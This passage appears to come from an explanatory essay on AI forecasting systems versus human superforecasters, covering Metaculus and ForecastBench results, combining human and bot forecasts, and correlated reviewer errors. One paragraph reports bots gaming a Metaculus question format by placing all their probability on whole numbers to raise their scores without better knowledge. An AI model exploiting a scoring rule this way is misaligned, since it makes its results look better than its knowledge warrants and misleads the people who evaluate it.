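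The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast and uses another language model to produce the final figure. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute could not distinguish the overall accuracy of this system, or of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, from that of the superforecasters. The result on the market questions is more interesting because they often concern unusual events, whereas anyone who can look up a lot of figures quickly has an advantage on the database questions.

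However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not answered the questions that the newer systems answered. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done, and it acknowledges that these estimates get less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity rests on "a snapshot, not a live competitor". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

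Dominus (2026) raises a different problem. Entrants receive the current market price with each market question, so they can score well by copying it. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had scored worse than the price they were given, and none had reliably beaten it once the number of forecasters tested was taken into account. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. If the two score about the same on these questions, it may therefore be because both stayed near the market price.

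Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids both weaknesses. In each season ten of its professional forecasters, or Pros, answer about 100 questions at the same time as AI bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* include "No human in the loop". Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts, mostly by taking the median. It then compares the bot team with the Pro team. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the score is

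100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If the bots gave 70 per cent to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 80, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
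| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored as if they had given a 57 per cent chance to outcomes that the Pros gave 70 per cent. By Metaculus's spring 2026 season, the equivalent figure was 69 per cent (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds the summer difference far too small to distinguish from luck. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027, and the two teams were already very close by the middle of 2026.

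Individually, the Pros still did better than the bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. This comparison understates how much the bots gain from working as a team, but it means that an organisation with access to the very best people might still prefer them to any one bot.

Bots have also competed with a much wider group of people in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest held three times a year. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, an AI won for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner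 in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The win is weaker evidence than the match with the Pros. The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants aren't necessarily the best available, and its scoring rewards being close to the right answer for longer, which should suit a program that can update at any hour. Bots can't win its prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches. Neither contest covers forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge on those, though competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

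### What a person adds to a good bot

None of these contests shows how well people and bots would do together, but we can use the scoring formula to calculate a minimum score for the average of their forecasts. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the average of two probabilities never scores worse than the midpoint of their separate scores. In the spring the Pros were 1.25 points ahead, so averaging the two teams' forecasts would have beaten the bots alone by at least 0.6 points. In the summer the minimum gain would have been about 0.1 points.

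Averaging the two teams' forecasts helps more when the teams disagree. Suppose the Pros give two events chances of 80 and 60 per cent, the bots give them 60 and 80, and both events happen. The teams get the same score, but an average of 70 per cent on both events beats either team by about one point per question. The teams showed some disagreement of this kind in the spring, when the Pros outscored the bots on 64 per cent of the questions but the bots often won by larger margins. Stern's averaging of two weather forecasts in Melbourne worked for the same reason.

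So people can still add accuracy to a system as good as they are, but the gain may not be worth the cost. A gain of 0.6 points is like raising the probability of the right outcome from 70 to 70.4 per cent, and Metaculus gave ten Pros three days for each question. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. By Olavson's test of the return on human time, the extra accuracy might justify that cost for a decision about a data centre but not for hundreds of routine questions.

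The best forecasters already use AI for research, so the Pros' results may not show what people could do unaided. Riviere treats his company's AI as another professional whose forecast he can learn from. This approach is closer to the Hybrid Forecasting Competition than to a contest between people and AI. It makes the human contribution harder to measure, because a person who has read the AI's forecast can no longer give an independent one.

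A person may contribute more by finding out why a bot went wrong. Telling the Future reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Fixing an agent's access to a page could improve many later forecasts, as standardising the colour names did at Amazon.

### Writing questions and proposing causes

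Forecasting starts with deciding what to ask, and part of this work is already automatic. ForecastBench fills in templates from its databases to produce questions such as whether a share price will be higher on one date than on another. Templates can produce any number of clear questions, but someone chose the databases and decided that their figures were worth forecasting.

Language models can also write questions. Cassi's system writes smaller questions to help answer the one it was given. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future and give probabilities for the possible outcomes. He sells such a system, and in this statement he doesn't say how often its questions are useful or clear.

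An example from Astral Codex Ten shows how a person and a program may divide the work, with the person deciding what matters and the program making the forecast and finding flaws in the question. The blog's writer wanted to know whether a new project to end respiratory infections would succeed. To make this measurable, he asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's program gave a 7 per cent chance within five minutes. Its output also included a warning that the United States does not routinely count colds across the population, so it might be impossible to tell whether the rate had halved, and a follow-up question about a smaller fall. The writer could have fixed his question before relying on the forecast.

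Writing clear questions is hard for people too. In the spring tournament, Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions for bots. In its Cup, Metaculus announces new questions three days before they open, partly so that forecasters can comment on them. Its staff also have to watch for bots exploiting a question's format. Metaculus had set up some questions with whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, as if decimals were possible. Bots could put all their probability on the whole numbers, which raised their scores without better knowledge of the subject, while people had to draw their forecasts on a screen and could not easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format once it discovered this.

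Questions about causes, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are harder still. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts in those conversations expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters.

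A good answer to a conditional question may not give the effect of a decision. If the car-parts distributor has usually cut the price of brake pads when sales were slow, its records will associate price cuts with low sales. A system can then accurately forecast low sales for months with a price cut, even though cutting the price raises sales. To choose a price, the distributor needs to know how much a cut would change sales, and a good record on conditional questions doesn't prove that a system can estimate that effect.

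The Trip.com agent does propose causes, but from a short list, since it is instructed to examine events that the user mentions or that appear in a calendar. When sales in two ordinary weeks exceeded the baseline by 2.5 per cent and then 18 per cent, it stored the ratios for later use. This is a reasonable way to correct the next forecast, but it doesn't explain why the gap grew. A planner who called the sales office might learn that a competing airline had dropped the route, which would change the forecast for the rest of the year. People can collect facts that no program has yet read, and Hindustan Times expects them to keep this advantage even as AI takes over more of the analysis.

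### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A company that has one model review another's forecasts gets an independent check only if the two models' errors are unrelated. Suppose an alarm catches 80 per cent of 600 faults and misses 120, and a reviewer also catches 80 per cent. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the alarm's, it will find 96 of the remaining 120 and leave 24. If it misses the same faults as the alarm, all 120 remain. The reviewer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so testing the reviewer alone can't show the company which case applies.

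*The Forecast Critic* doesn't measure this overlap. The researchers created its artificial faults, and Chronos, a different kind of model from the reviewers, produced the real forecasts. But its results give some cause for concern when read beside the Trip.com study. All the reviewers were weakest at noticing that a forecast lacked an expected spike, and TimesFM made a related error when it forecast normal sales through the Spring Festival. A forecasting model that ignores a coming event and a reviewer that doesn't notice the omission would fail on the same products in the same weeks.

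They can also share an error because they share the data. The reviewer judges a forecast by the history on the chart, so, like Oracle's alerts, it can miss corrupted sales data that have distorted both the history and the forecast. In Victoria, on the day of the takeover, it would have had no reason to flag a forecast at the old level, which would have looked reasonable beside past sales. A second language model, however capable, would have needed the news of the takeover to catch the error.

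The Trip.com agent also reviews its own log for changes that lack evidence or have an implausible effect. This may catch a careless entry, but if the agent has chosen the wrong holiday from last year as its guide, it will probably accept that choice again. Its later comparison with actual sales is a better check because the sales don't depend on the agent's reasoning, although they arrive too late to correct that forecast.

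The Metaculus tournaments offer indirect evidence that AI forecasters share errors. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. If the bots' errors had been unrelated, a team of ten should have cancelled more of them than a team of two and scored better. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the top ten. Weak bots explain at least part of that difference, so team size alone can't show how much the errors overlap.

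In a survey after the spring season, the ten highest-placed bot makers who replied, excluding Metaculus's own bots, all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Jan Flatley-Feldman, who built the highest-placed bot with public code, included xAI's model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of his other models. Metaculus likewise suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another instead of just making the teams bigger.

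A company choosing a reviewer could apply the same idea. It would collect past forecasts whose faults people have since confirmed, including faults the existing alarm missed, and run each candidate reviewer on them using only what was known at the time. The most useful candidate finds the most of those missed faults for a tolerable number of false alarms, even if another has a higher overall F1 score. The collection has to include faults that people found by other means, such as a random audit or a customer's complaint, because a collection of only faults that a language model once flagged would leave out the ones language models tend to miss.
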